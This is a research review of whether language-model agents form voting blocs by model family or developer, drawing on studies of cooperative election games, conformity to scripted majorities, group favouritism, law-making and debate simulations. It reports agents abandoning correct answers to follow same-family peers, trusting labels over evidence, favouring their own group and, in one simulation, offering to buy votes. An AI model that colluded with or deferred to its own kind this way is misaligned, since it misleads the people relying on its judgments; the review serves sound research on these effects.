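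There is only weak evidence that the two Claude agents in the mixed world formed an alliance. One wrote a statistical article that cited four earlier papers from inside the simulation, including one by the other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organised research programme, but the citation doesn't show how either agent voted.

Explicit deals over votes almost never went through. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two trades across all five worlds. In one of those trades, the seller publicly rejected the deal and returned the payment. Counting offers would therefore greatly overstate how many alliances affected votes.

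The released logs would allow a first test for developer blocs in the mixed world. Ten agents can be divided into groups of two, two, three and three in 6,300 ways, enough for a permutation test. However, any developer bloc in these logs would consist of copies of one model.

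## Do models form blocs when they are told who made whom?

Language models that are told one another's model families often split along family lines when they vote. They split in much the same way when the family names are false or replaced with colours, so a split in a group with visible names is not evidence that models from one developer think alike.

### Elections with and without family names

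Del Giudice and colleagues ran the most direct test, using cooperative games. Each group had nine, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families. All agents in a family were copies of one small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The five models were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM.

In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, possibly itself, and sends a short message to two peers. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds once it is no larger than the smallest family was at the start. All agents succeed or fail together, so none gains by backing its own family.

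Only a few words differed between the conditions with and without labels. With labels, the instructions called an agent "a Qwen agent", for example, instead of "an agent", and the list of peers included each peer's family.

The researchers also adapted Leader Election to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agents exchanged answers while they elected a leader, and the leader's answer became the group's.

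For each run, a community detection algorithm grouped the agents by how often they followed one another's votes. The table gives the match between those groups and the labels or real families, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Each range covers all group sizes, with families of equal and unequal size:

| What agents saw | Groups compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
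|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | real families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| True family names | real families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Shuffled family names | names shown | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Shuffled family names | real families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Shuffled colours | colours shown | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 | not tested |

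In the two games, the researchers' tests detected a split in all 24 configurations with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

The shuffled names are the strongest evidence that the label matters more than the model. The highest matches with real families, 0.18 and 0.29, came from groups of nine with unequal families, where the false names partly overlapped with the real families. The shuffled colours avoided this overlap because each colour covered at least two families and each family had at least two colours. With these colours, the match with real families in groups of nine was between −0.12 and 0.01, so the models no longer split by family.

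The models could not have corrected a false label on their own. When asked which family they belonged to, models given no label answered correctly 35% of the time. Models given a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in only 11%.

Real similarity may still strengthen a split that a label has started. For nine agents in equal families, the match in Leader Election was 0.53 with true names and 0.35 with shuffled ones. It was also higher when each colour stood for one real family (0.43) than when the colours were shuffled (0.28). But in Exclusion, shuffled colours produced the cleaner split (0.95 against 0.82), so the pattern doesn't hold in general.

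### What the split costs

Groups with true family names took longer to decide and failed more often:

| Game and number of agents | Success without and with names | Rounds without and with names | Tokens without and with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100%, 96% | 6.9, 9.8 | 91,000, 161,000 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99%, 86% | 7.2, 10.5 | 114,000, 208,000 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99%, 84% | 7.9, 10.9 | 216,000, 403,000 |
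| Exclusion, 9 | 100%, 89% | 12.0, 13.9 | 166,000, 227,000 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83%, 50% | 17.3, 18.8 | 219,000, 295,000 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8%, 0% | 29.9, 30.0 | 623,000, 711,000 |

On average, groups given names took 30% more rounds and used 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group completed within the 30-round limit.

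On GPQA-Diamond, success fell from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with 12. A run also counted as a failure if the group never elected a leader, so these figures don't measure how often names led a group to a wrong answer.

One published transcript shows how models can form a bloc when they are told who made whom. An agent running on Qwen had the right answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had answered C. It wrote in its reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen peers sent it messages in favour of C, and it switched to C. The agent it had voted for later won the group's election with seven of nine votes, and the group submitted C.

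### Did the agents follow a name or a writing style?

Copies of one model write alike, so agents might have been drawn to a familiar style. To check this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated how well each agent's model predicted its peers' messages. Models predicted messages from their own real family slightly better. The gap was at most 0.07 per character in natural log probability, which makes each character about 7% more probable on average. It appeared with and without labels, and when the labels were shuffled, it still followed the real family.

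The researchers then calculated the probability that an agent's model assigned to each peer's vote, given everything the agent had read before it voted. Without labels, votes from the agent's own family were barely more probable than other votes. With labels, the difference grew, and when the labels were shuffled, it matched the labels rather than the agents' actual families. Style was about equally familiar in every condition, so it can't explain why the groups split only when the agents saw labels.

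The second calculation doesn't completely isolate the label, though. Agents preferred to write to peers with their own label, so an agent had probably read more messages from those peers when it voted, and this could explain some of the difference. The label would still be the original cause, but part of its effect would come from changing who writes to whom.

### Would a model give up a right answer for its own family?

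In these games, agents could choose whom to contact, and the two main games had no right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used questions with right answers and gave models no choice of whom to hear from. They tested 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again in a fresh conversation, along with answers from seven scripted participants, who all gave the same wrong letter without explanation.

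In the family condition, a Llama model, for example, read that it was a Llama model and that the others were either Llama or GPT models. Only the labels on the seven answers changed. The table shows how often models gave up their right answer for the majority's wrong one:

| Label on the wrong majority | Answer only | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
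| GPT | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

Models conformed more often when told the others were from their own family than when given no labels, but the rise is not significant (3.1 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 6.7). Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to one small Llama model, which conformed in 40.8% of trials without labels and less often with any label. Without that model, the rise is 4.4 points and significant. A result that depends on dropping a model after seeing the data is weak evidence, but 10 of the 12 models did conform more to their own family.

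The fall for GPT majorities is clearer, at 6.4 points. It accounts for about two-thirds of the 9.5-point gap between the two labelled majorities, so the models discounted the other family more than they favoured their own. They discounted an arbitrary colour group even more, which suggests that the fall wasn't specific to GPT, the only other family in the experiment.

With reasoning, most of the effect disappears, and neither family label changes conformity significantly compared with no label. The gap between the two labelled majorities shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.3 but remains significant (1.5 to 5.1). The relative difference shrinks less. Without reasoning, models followed a wrong majority labelled as their own family 2.4 times as often as one labelled as GPT, and with reasoning 1.7 times as often.

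Labels also changed how models reacted to a correct dissenter. When one of the seven participants gave the right answer and was labeled as GPT, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own family rose from 16.4% to 21.6%. If a panel shows names, a judge from another developer could therefore make a mistaken majority more persuasive by disagreeing with it. This rise, too, disappeared when the models used reasoning.

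The participants never replied and each model answered only once, so the experiment measures a first reaction to a label. It can't show whether a group of real models would split.

### What happens when favouring a group has a price?

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, attributed less importance to labels. The study tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, one at a time, by putting eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it could give points only to those two, while in the other it could also keep some for itself.

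Favouritism here is the number of points an agent gives its own group minus the number it gives the other group. In GPT-4.1-mini, a label alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism when the agent gave up nothing by giving points, and 1.8 when it could keep points for itself. Across the 12 models with a clear label effect, median favouritism fell from about 6 points to about 2.

Part of this fall occurred because most models without any history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten points, which left fewer to divide unevenly. The wording of the free version also seems to increase favouritism. Deleting its remark "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, even though giving was still free.

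Experience had a larger effect than the label when giving points away meant keeping fewer. After ten rounds of dividing points with the others, favouritism among agents running on GPT-4.1-mini rose by a further 3.8 points. The rise was between about 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents with a history also kept fewer points, so part of this rise may again be due to their giving more points away overall.

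Chen replaced the real history with a scripted one. GPT-4.1 favoured its own group by 6.4 points after a history in which each group had favoured itself, and by 0.8 points after one in which everyone had split evenly. When its own group had given more to the other side, it favoured the other side by 6.4 points. All 15 models reversed direction in this way. Arithmetic can't explain these results, and the agents apparently copied what they had seen their group do.

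Some newer models showed no label effect. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. But after a scripted history of favouritism, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, Sonnet by 5.7 and Opus by only 0.8. A group of such models could start without blocs and still form them if its members saw others take sides.

These groups had meaningless names, and the agents in each ran on the same model. The study therefore shows how labels and experience can combine, but not whether a real developer's name would have the same effect.

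### Loyalty or a way to coordinate?

The agents in the voting games may have split because they used the family labels to coordinate, rather than out of loyalty. In Leader Election, nine agents have to agree on one of nine nearly identical candidates. Family names are one of the few things that distinguish the candidates, so "vote for a Qwen agent" is an easy proposal to make and follow.

This explanation fits Exclusion especially well. The group wins when three agents are left, and each of the three families has three agents. The instructions don't point out this match, but an agent that sees the labels can easily work it out. Splits were also much stronger in Exclusion than in Leader Election. In one transcript, a GPT-OSS agent with a false Nemotron label noted in round 1 that it didn't yet know the others' strategies, and decided to try coordinating with the other Nemotron agents. Colours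 also worked as labels, which fits the explanation because a colour has no reputation that could earn loyalty.

Labels made agreement slower, however, when they should have made it faster if agents used them only to reach agreement. Agents could still have been trying to coordinate and failed, because a label helps an agent find two or three allies but can't produce a 75% majority when no family is that large. Groups without labels had to settle on an individual from the start.

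Groups with unequal families are a better test of pure coordination, the idea that agents act only to reach agreement. If 25 agents come in families of nine, six, four, three and three, the largest family is an obvious place to look for a leader, so coordination should be easier than among five families of five. But Del Giudice and colleagues found no significant difference between equal and unequal families in how much labels hindered agreement. That counts against pure coordination, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

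Some messages also refer to a family's interests. A Qwen agent with a false GPT label wrote that backing a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence". The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked agents who should "represent the group" and told them that the leader would be its only channel to humans. Electing a representative could easily prompt the kind of language people use about political parties.

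Soffer and colleagues gave each model seven scripted answers, so coordination between models can't explain their results. Models may instead have read a label as a sign of reliability, like the agent that trusted Qwen models. When the researchers called some participants "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned", models without this credential followed a wrong majority in 18.9% of trials if the majority had it and 11.8% if the majority also lacked it. The credential mattered more than belonging to the same group. But a colour gives no information about reliability, so this explanation is incomplete. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned to favour their own group from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

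Fixed loyalty is the least convincing explanation, since Chen could reverse favouritism by changing what an agent had seen. Coordination probably explains much of the split in Exclusion, and a learned habit of trusting one's own label probably explains the conformity results. Both may contribute to the results in Leader Election.

A variant of Leader Election could separate the two explanations. In each run, the researchers could announce that a random draw had picked, say, agent 4 as a suggested leader. If agents use family names only as a way to agree, they should elect agent 4 and the split should disappear. If they prefer leaders with their own label, agents with a different label from agent 4 should resist more often than those with the same one.

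### Why did a preference appear in Agent Island without any names?

Without labels, Del Giudice and colleagues found no blocs. Yet in Agent Island, where names were hidden too, Murphy found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own developer. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in several ways:

| | Cooperative games | Agent Island |
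|---|---|---|
| Models | Five small open-weight models, several copies of each | 49 models, many of them leading commercial ones, never two copies in a game |
| Incentive | All agents succeed or fail together | One player wins |
| What voters read | Short messages from some peers | Speeches by both finalists and the voter's own memory of the game |
| Measure | Whether agents follow one another's votes | Whether a voter backs a finalist from its own developer |
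| Amount of data | 50 runs per configuration | 3,601 pairs of a voter and a finalist |

The measure may matter most, because a weak preference changes agreement only slightly. A preference of 8.3 points raises agreement between two like-minded voters only from 50% to 51.4%. If agents wrote to their own family and other families equally often, the ratio of agreement within families to agreement between families would be about 1.03. In the unlabelled groups of 12 with equal families, that ratio had a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06. The cooperative games could therefore easily have missed a preference as small as the one in Agent Island. Requiring four separate tests to succeed made a weak preference even harder to detect.

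The ratio in Leader Election was 1.16 at first, well above 1.03, but the families used different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. With the same settings for every family, the ratio fell to 0.99. Agent Island compared commercial models from many developers, and differences in settings could have had a similar effect there, for example by making the speeches of one developer's models more alike.

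There is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, whose models had the strongest preference in Agent Island. In Leader Election, without labels, GPT-OSS assigned slightly higher probability to the votes of its own copies than to other votes. However, this difference disappeared when the researchers replaced Gemma with another model, so it seems to depend on which other models are in the group.

Incentives could also matter, because agents in Leader Election had no reason to care who won, as long as someone did. If models reward play that resembles their own, they had much more play to judge in the elimination rounds of Agent Island than in Leader Election.

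The absence of blocs in the cooperative games is more informative in one respect, because the players were copies of one model. Copies should have more in common than two different models from the same developer, so they should have formed strong blocs if likeness alone were enough to produce them.

A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to both studies. The records of Leader Election include each agent's vote, so researchers could check how often agents without labels back a candidate from their own family, adjusting for each candidate's popularity with everyone else. With nine to 25 votes per round and 50 runs per configuration, this check should be far more sensitive to a small preference than a search for whole blocs.

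### How far does hiding the names help?

Hiding family names takes little effort, and it prevented a measurable split in every unlabelled configuration of the two cooperative games. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the program running the group use the names for record-keeping and assigning tasks, but show agents only what they need to know about each other's abilities.

Evidence from another kind of identity, personas, supports this. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and had two peers argue for different wrong answers. Agents more often adopted the answer of the peer whose persona was more like their own, and removing the persona descriptions brought this bias close to zero. With the descriptions visible, telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits also reduced the bias and worked better than two more elaborate prompts.

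However, descriptions of ability can also act as labels. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, a safety credential increased conformity to a wrong majority more than a family name did. If three agents on a panel are all described as "strong at mathematics", others may defer to them as a group even when they are wrong.

Hiding group names also doesn't stop favouritism if agents keep recognisable individual names. In Chen's study, agents still favoured members of their own group when group names were hidden, because they remembered who had given what to whom. Once the candidates had new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 OpenAI models and from 6.6 points to 0.1 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

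Changing the names regularly would prevent this, but agents would then lose useful information about who has been reliable. The stronger models in that study used such information well, giving more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. The four smallest models still favoured their own group.

Models could also reveal their families in conversation. None did so in the unlabelled games, and these small models often couldn't identify their own family. Larger commercial models may be better at this, so a system that relies on anonymity should probably check messages for developers' names.

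Hiding names also didn't prevent the preference in Agent Island. For panels that only need a verdict, it is safer to collect each model's answer before that model sees any peers, as Soffer and colleagues recommend, so that a peer's label can't influence the first answer. Neither method removes views or mistakes that the models already share.

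## Do blocs last from round to round?

Researchers have mostly measured how often a single model changes its vote or how quickly a whole group agrees. Neither measure shows whether the same models keep voting together. But the results suggest that a developer bloc could break up within a few rounds or last to the end of a discussion, depending largely on how the discussion is set up.

### Five rounds of law-making

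In NomicLaw, Hota and Jokinen gave their ten open-weight models four legal dilemmas about AI, such as a crash involving a self-driving car. In each round, every model voted for one of the ten proposed rules, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points. Models could see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores. There were 24 mixed runs of five rounds each, and the models' memories were empty at the start of every run. The researchers also ran groups of five copies of one model:

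| Measure | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Vote persistence | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Coalition switch rate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Bloc stability | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Edge density | 0.11 | 0.25 |

In mixed groups, a model voted for the same author in consecutive rounds only 28% of the time. Random votes among ten proposals would give 10%, but self-voting could explain the difference without any alliances. Most models voted for themselves in 15% to 33% of rounds. A model with no allies that voted for itself throughout a quarter of its runs, and voted at random for other models in the rest, would repeat its vote 33% of the time.

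Copies voted for themselves much more often. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds and Qwen3 in 74%, which may explain much of the higher persistence in those groups. Random votes would also match more often in those groups (20% of the time), because there are only five proposals.

The mixed groups' switch rate and their bloc stability of 0.55 are almost exactly what chance would produce, so they are no evidence that models on the winning side in one round tended to stay there. A bloc here is the winning side, and the stability score counts the round in which a model first joins as a round of staying. If a model lands on the winning side by chance in 27% of rounds, its expected switch rate is 0.39 (2 × 0.27 × 0.73), and its bloc stability averages 0.53 if it joins at all.

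Edge density is the share of possible links between models that one round of votes creates. Hota and Jokinen interpret the difference as sparse cross-voting in mixed groups and denser mutual support among copies, but group size alone explains it. If each of n models casts one vote, there are n votes and n(n − 1) possible links from one model to another:

edge density = n / [n(n − 1)] = 1 / (n − 1)

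This gives 1/9, or 0.11, for ten models and 1/4, or 0.25, for five. The reported standard deviation is 0.00 in both settings, as expected if the score is the same however the models vote. The score apparently counts self-votes as links, since otherwise it would vary with how often models voted for themselves.

Hota and Jokinen group the models by voting style but don't report whether models from one developer voted together. The three Phi models fell into one group and the two Gemma models into another, while the two Llama models were in different groups. Models with similar styles don't necessarily vote alike, since two models that always vote for themselves have the same style but never agree.

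Hota and Jokinen say the logs record the model behind each agent and its votes in every round, so the logs could be used to test whether models from the same developer vote together. Over 24 runs, each of the five pairs that share a developer has 96 chances to vote alike in two consecutive rounds, or 480 in all. If votes were random, the pairs would match in both rounds about five times. The number expected without blocs is higher than that because some models were more popular than others. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds, while Llama 3 won one. Researchers should therefore compare the five pairs with the other 40. They should also check whether the prompts revealed which model was behind each agent, since visible names can create blocs by themselves.

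### More disagreement, but the same answers

Models changed sides much less in a study of opinion questions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international surveys on political and social issues. Some groups were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Others combined three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol). The mixed groups drew on Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

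Each model first answered the survey question alone. In every later turn, a model replied to a peer's argument, rated its agreement with it, and gave its current answer to the question. Peers saw the reply but not the agreement rating or the current answer. Some turns included an instruction to seek common ground, some an instruction to stress-test every position, and some neither.

These are the results for groups of two:

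| Group | Replies leaning towards disagreement, no tone instruction | Same, with the stress-test instruction | Final answer differs from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 12.3% | 12.0% | 5.4% |
| Different models from one developer | 23.7% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Models from different developers | 21.0% | 43.7% | 5.5% |

Without a tone instruction, two models from the same developer disagreed about as often as two from different developers. With the stress-test instruction, models from different developers disagreed almost twice as often, but they didn't change their final answers any more often. A researcher who measured blocs from the models' replies could therefore find a difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs that depends on one sentence in the prompt.

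In groups of two and three models, 92.2% to 96.6% of final answers matched the first ones. Part of this stability must come from models that agreed from the start and had no reason to change their answers. Without a tone instruction, 65% to 92% of replies expressed strong agreement with the peer's argument. The figures for unchanged answers therefore don't show how long a disagreement lasts.

After a peer pushed back, models switched answers about one time in nine in mixed pairs, and about one time in five when both models came from the same developer, whether or not they were copies of the same model (calculated from Qian's counts). If this held in a larger mixed group, models from one developer would persuade each other more easily than they persuaded outsiders, and their bloc could grow tighter. But the three kinds of pair involved different models, and the comparison is based on fewer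 than 70 switches in total.

Qian also tested whether stronger opposition would make the models switch answers. In 300 cases from the mixed pairs, one model received a private instruction to oppose the other's central conclusion. Among the models that faced this opposition, the share of replies leaning towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of models that switched answers rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

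Blocs seem to be this stable partly because models stick to an answer once they have given it. When Qwen saw only the question, it gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% on average. By its next turn, when its own answer was in the conversation, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Showing models their private first votes again in later rounds may therefore make blocs last longer.

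No group in Qian's study had two models from one developer and a third from another, so none could contain a developer bloc. The study does show that individual models can keep their positions from round to round, and a bloc whose members all did so would last too.

### Groups that come to agree

Other groups converge almost completely. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told three models from different developers to reach consensus on the quality of a paper, all 600 discussions ended in agreement within ten rounds, so no blocs could remain in the final vote.

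In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues studied much longer discussions. They connected 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network, told each to start out for, against or neutral on a subject such as Bitcoin or veganism, and let neighbours exchange messages for 80 rounds. A separate model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

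The networks drifted towards opposing Bitcoin and supporting veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side, rather than settling on the average of their starting views. Yazici and colleagues attribute this to biases from the model's training. Assigned opinions therefore seem to give way over time to the model's own leaning. If the same happens in mixed groups, blocs that researchers create by assigning roles would not last as long as blocs based on real differences between models.

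Different models can also converge on different answers. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of agents, with all agents in a population following the answer probabilities of a single model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent remembered its last five games. Nearly every population came to use only one word, although some large Llama populations never settled.

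The four models tested had nearly identical initial preferences for the words "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Chance mattered less as populations grew. With the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations chose "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000.

Models from two developers could agree before they interact and disagree afterwards, because they react differently to the same history. This would be most likely if they interacted mainly with models from their own developer. Flint and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work, so nobody knows whether all the models would settle on one word or each developer's models would keep their own.

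Discussions that produce text rather than votes are harder to interpret. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025), groups of two, three or five different models chose short thematic labels for online comments. The labels shared more words after more rounds, but the overlap increased little after the fourth. In groups of five with the most formal instructions, the average overlap score rose from 0.62 after one round to 0.72 after four, then fell to 0.71.

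The groups of five included two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Midway through the discussions, the labels from Mistral and Google's Gemma moved closest to what Llama 3.3 had written earlier. Parfenova and colleagues don't single out Maverick as following Llama 3.3. There is therefore no sign of a Llama bloc, although they did not test for one.

Models can adopt the same wording without coming to share an opinion. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models reused more and more of each other's words, but the similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. A bloc could therefore seem to dissolve just because all the models had adopted the same phrases. Votes can also mislead. *Silent Dissent* found traces of an agent's original reasoning after the agent had given in to a majority, even when the researchers hid its earlier answer from it.

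### What decides whether models hold out or converge?

These studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Group | Reason to agree | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hota and Jokinen | ten different models | points mainly for winning with one's own proposal | 5 rounds | no winner in 25% of rounds |
| Qian | two or three models | none, apart from the tone of some turns | 4 or 5 turns | over 92% of final answers unchanged |
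| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, paper ratings | three models from three developers | told to seek consensus | up to 10 rounds | full agreement |
| Yazici and colleagues | 20 copies of one model | usually told how much weight to give neighbours | 80 rounds | disagreement fell by about three-quarters on Bitcoin |
| Flint and colleagues | copies of one model | points for matching | up to 1,000 rounds | nearly always one word |

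Pressure to agree probably explains much of the contrast, and there is some evidence for this within a single study. When Yazici and colleagues stopped telling agents exactly how much weight to give their own views, final disagreement nearly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165. But pressure doesn't always produce agreement. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which recreates the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict, including all nine that used GPT-4o.

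The type of question matters too, though no study here varied it alone. When models rate a paper from 1 to 10, one that gives a 4 and one that gives an 8 can both move to 6. A yes-or-no vote has no middle option, so the models can agree only if one side switches. On factual questions, a model may also switch because it finds a mistake in its answer, which is less likely on matters of opinion.

Some models change their verdicts less often than others. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models judged everyday conflicts and had up to four rounds to agree. The instructions told them to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach consensus. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed at first, Gemini changed its verdict in 89% of cases and GPT in about 1%. When GPT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed at first, Claude changed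 its verdict in 83% of cases and GPT in 9%.

However, GPT's resistance to changing its verdict depended on the order of answers. In those debates, both models answered at the same time, so GPT gave its verdict before seeing the other model's. When models answered in turn, GPT readily adopted verdicts that others had already given. This fits Qian's finding that a model becomes much more confident in an answer after giving it. The speaking order can therefore create or hide a bloc. If A1 speaks first and A2 second, A2 may follow A1 simply because A1's is the only answer so far.

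Visible votes have a similar effect. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok 4 voted on one another's answers to graduate-level science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when models could see the votes already cast. Some models cited the majority when explaining their choice. In a mixed group, visible votes would probably help whichever bloc votes first and lead other models to vote with it, so the final majority could be much larger than the original bloc.

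### How many rounds are enough?

A bloc that is slowly dissolving can look permanent if the discussion is short. Yazici and colleagues compared their networks with the DeGroot model, a classic model of opinion formation. In it, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and those of the people they listen to. The model predicted well how fast the agents converged, but it did not predict their final opinions.

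Applied to two blocs of equal size, the model gives a simple result. Suppose every model gives a total weight w to its own bloc and 1 − w to the other, spread evenly within each. The gap between the blocs' average opinions then shrinks by the same factor in every round:

gap after k rounds = starting gap × (2w − 1)^k

If models give 60% of the weight to their own bloc, the gap falls to a fifth of its size in a single round. If they give it 95%, 59% of the gap remains after five rounds, the length of a NomicLaw run, and almost none of it remains after 80. The blocs in the second case would look stable in most experiments, even though they are moving toward full consensus.

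A gap can also stop shrinking before it closes. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a second force to the DeGroot model, a constant pull towards a fixed view of the model's own, which they call its anchor:

next opinion = current opinion − α × (current opinion − peer's opinion) − β × (current opinion − own anchor)

Here α is the strength of the pull towards the peer and β the strength of the pull towards the anchor. For two blocs with different anchors, each treated as a single agent, the gap settles at

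final gap = gap between anchors × β / (β + 2α)

If the two pulls are equally strong, a third of the gap between the anchors remains however long the discussion lasts. If β is zero, the blocs merge completely. If models from one developer had similar anchors, the pull toward those anchors could make a developer bloc last indefinitely.

The evidence for anchors is limited so far. Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds, then tested whether anchors estimated from some runs predicted how opinions changed in others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchors explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% without them. For Qwen3-32B they didn't help, and for gpt-oss-20b they made the predictions much worse. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and nobody has compared the anchors of two models from the same developer.

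Researchers need enough rounds to see whether the developer gap keeps shrinking or levels off. If the gap is 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13 in the first three rounds, it is falling by about a fifth each time and could well reach zero. If it then stays at 0.12 for ten rounds, the bloc will probably last.

### When friends and enemies form factions

Blocs could also last because models keep track of who is on their side. Sociologists have studied this as "social balance" since 1946, when Fritz Heider proposed that people feel uneasy if their friendships and hostilities don't fit together, for example when two of their friends are enemies. His rules are that a friend's friend is a friend, a friend's enemy is an enemy, an enemy's friend is an enemy, and an enemy's enemy is a friend. If everyone follows all four, a group ends up as either one friendly faction or two that are hostile to each other. In 1967,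 James Davis dropped the rule about an enemy's enemy, which allows three or more factions.

*Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) tested whether language models behave this way. Three copies of a model started with positive or negative ties to each other, in all 64 possible combinations. In each of ten rounds, every copy saw the current ties and updated its own. Groups of Llama 3 70B ended in a balanced state in 19% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording of the task. Most of the balanced groups of Llama models were a single friendly faction, while those of Mistral models were most often three copies all hostile to one another.

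Mistral reached balance much less often, in 8% to 23% of runs, but its balanced groups seemed to last longer. Of the runs that started with a balanced group, 84% of Mistral's had the same ties after ten rounds, compared with 47% for Llama 3 70B and 17% for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

This may reflect inertia more than factions. Five of the 64 starting combinations (7.8%) are already balanced, and in two of Mistral's five settings, exactly 7.8% of runs ended in balance. That is the share to expect if the agents never changed a tie. A faction can therefore last because its members actively support each other or because the agents don't update anything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could disturb a faction, for instance by having one member vote against the others, and see whether it recovers.

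The agents had no topic to discuss and nothing to vote on. They were all copies of one model, so only the starting ties and chance could determine which agents grouped together. Lasting factions can therefore form without any difference between the models.

### One discussion or many topics?

A bloc can last within a discussion, when the same models keep agreeing as they return to one question. It can also last across topics, when models that agree on taxes, for example, also agree on medical ethics. All the results above concern blocs within a discussion. Most describe individual models or the spread of opinion in the whole group, and none describes pairs of models from the same developer in a mixed group.

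Anyone who uses a fixed panel for many decisions would care more about whether blocs persist across topics. NomicLaw comes closest to measuring this, because the same ten models faced four dilemmas. After accounting for which model wrote each proposal, Hota and Jokinen found no significant differences between the dilemmas in how likely a proposal was to win. The popularity of a model's proposals may therefore carry over from one topic to another, but the result doesn't show whether the same models supported them each time.

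In the private answers that Barmettler collected, leading models agreed closely on a Swiss political questionnaire but then split on real referendums. Agreement on one set of questions may therefore not extend to the next.

If models start each topic with an empty memory, a pair that keeps voting together must share views or voting habits. If they remember earlier topics, they may also be returning past support. In Chen's experiments, agents that remembered how others had divided points favoured their own group more strongly. Researchers could run the same series of topics with and without memory and compare how often pairs from the same developer vote together. If the developer gap grew from topic to topic only when models had memory, that would suggest loyalty built up over time.

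Researchers could already run the version without memory on the NomicLaw logs. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they could calculate how often the two voted for the same proposal on each dilemma, then check whether the pairs that agreed most on one dilemma also agreed most on the other three. With only 30 rounds per dilemma, the estimate for any single pair would be rough, but a strong tendency across all pairs should still be visible.

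## Can one model be the swing vote?

One model can decide a majority vote only when the others are evenly divided, which is rare in groups that broadly agree. No study appears to have identified a language model that regularly casts the deciding vote.

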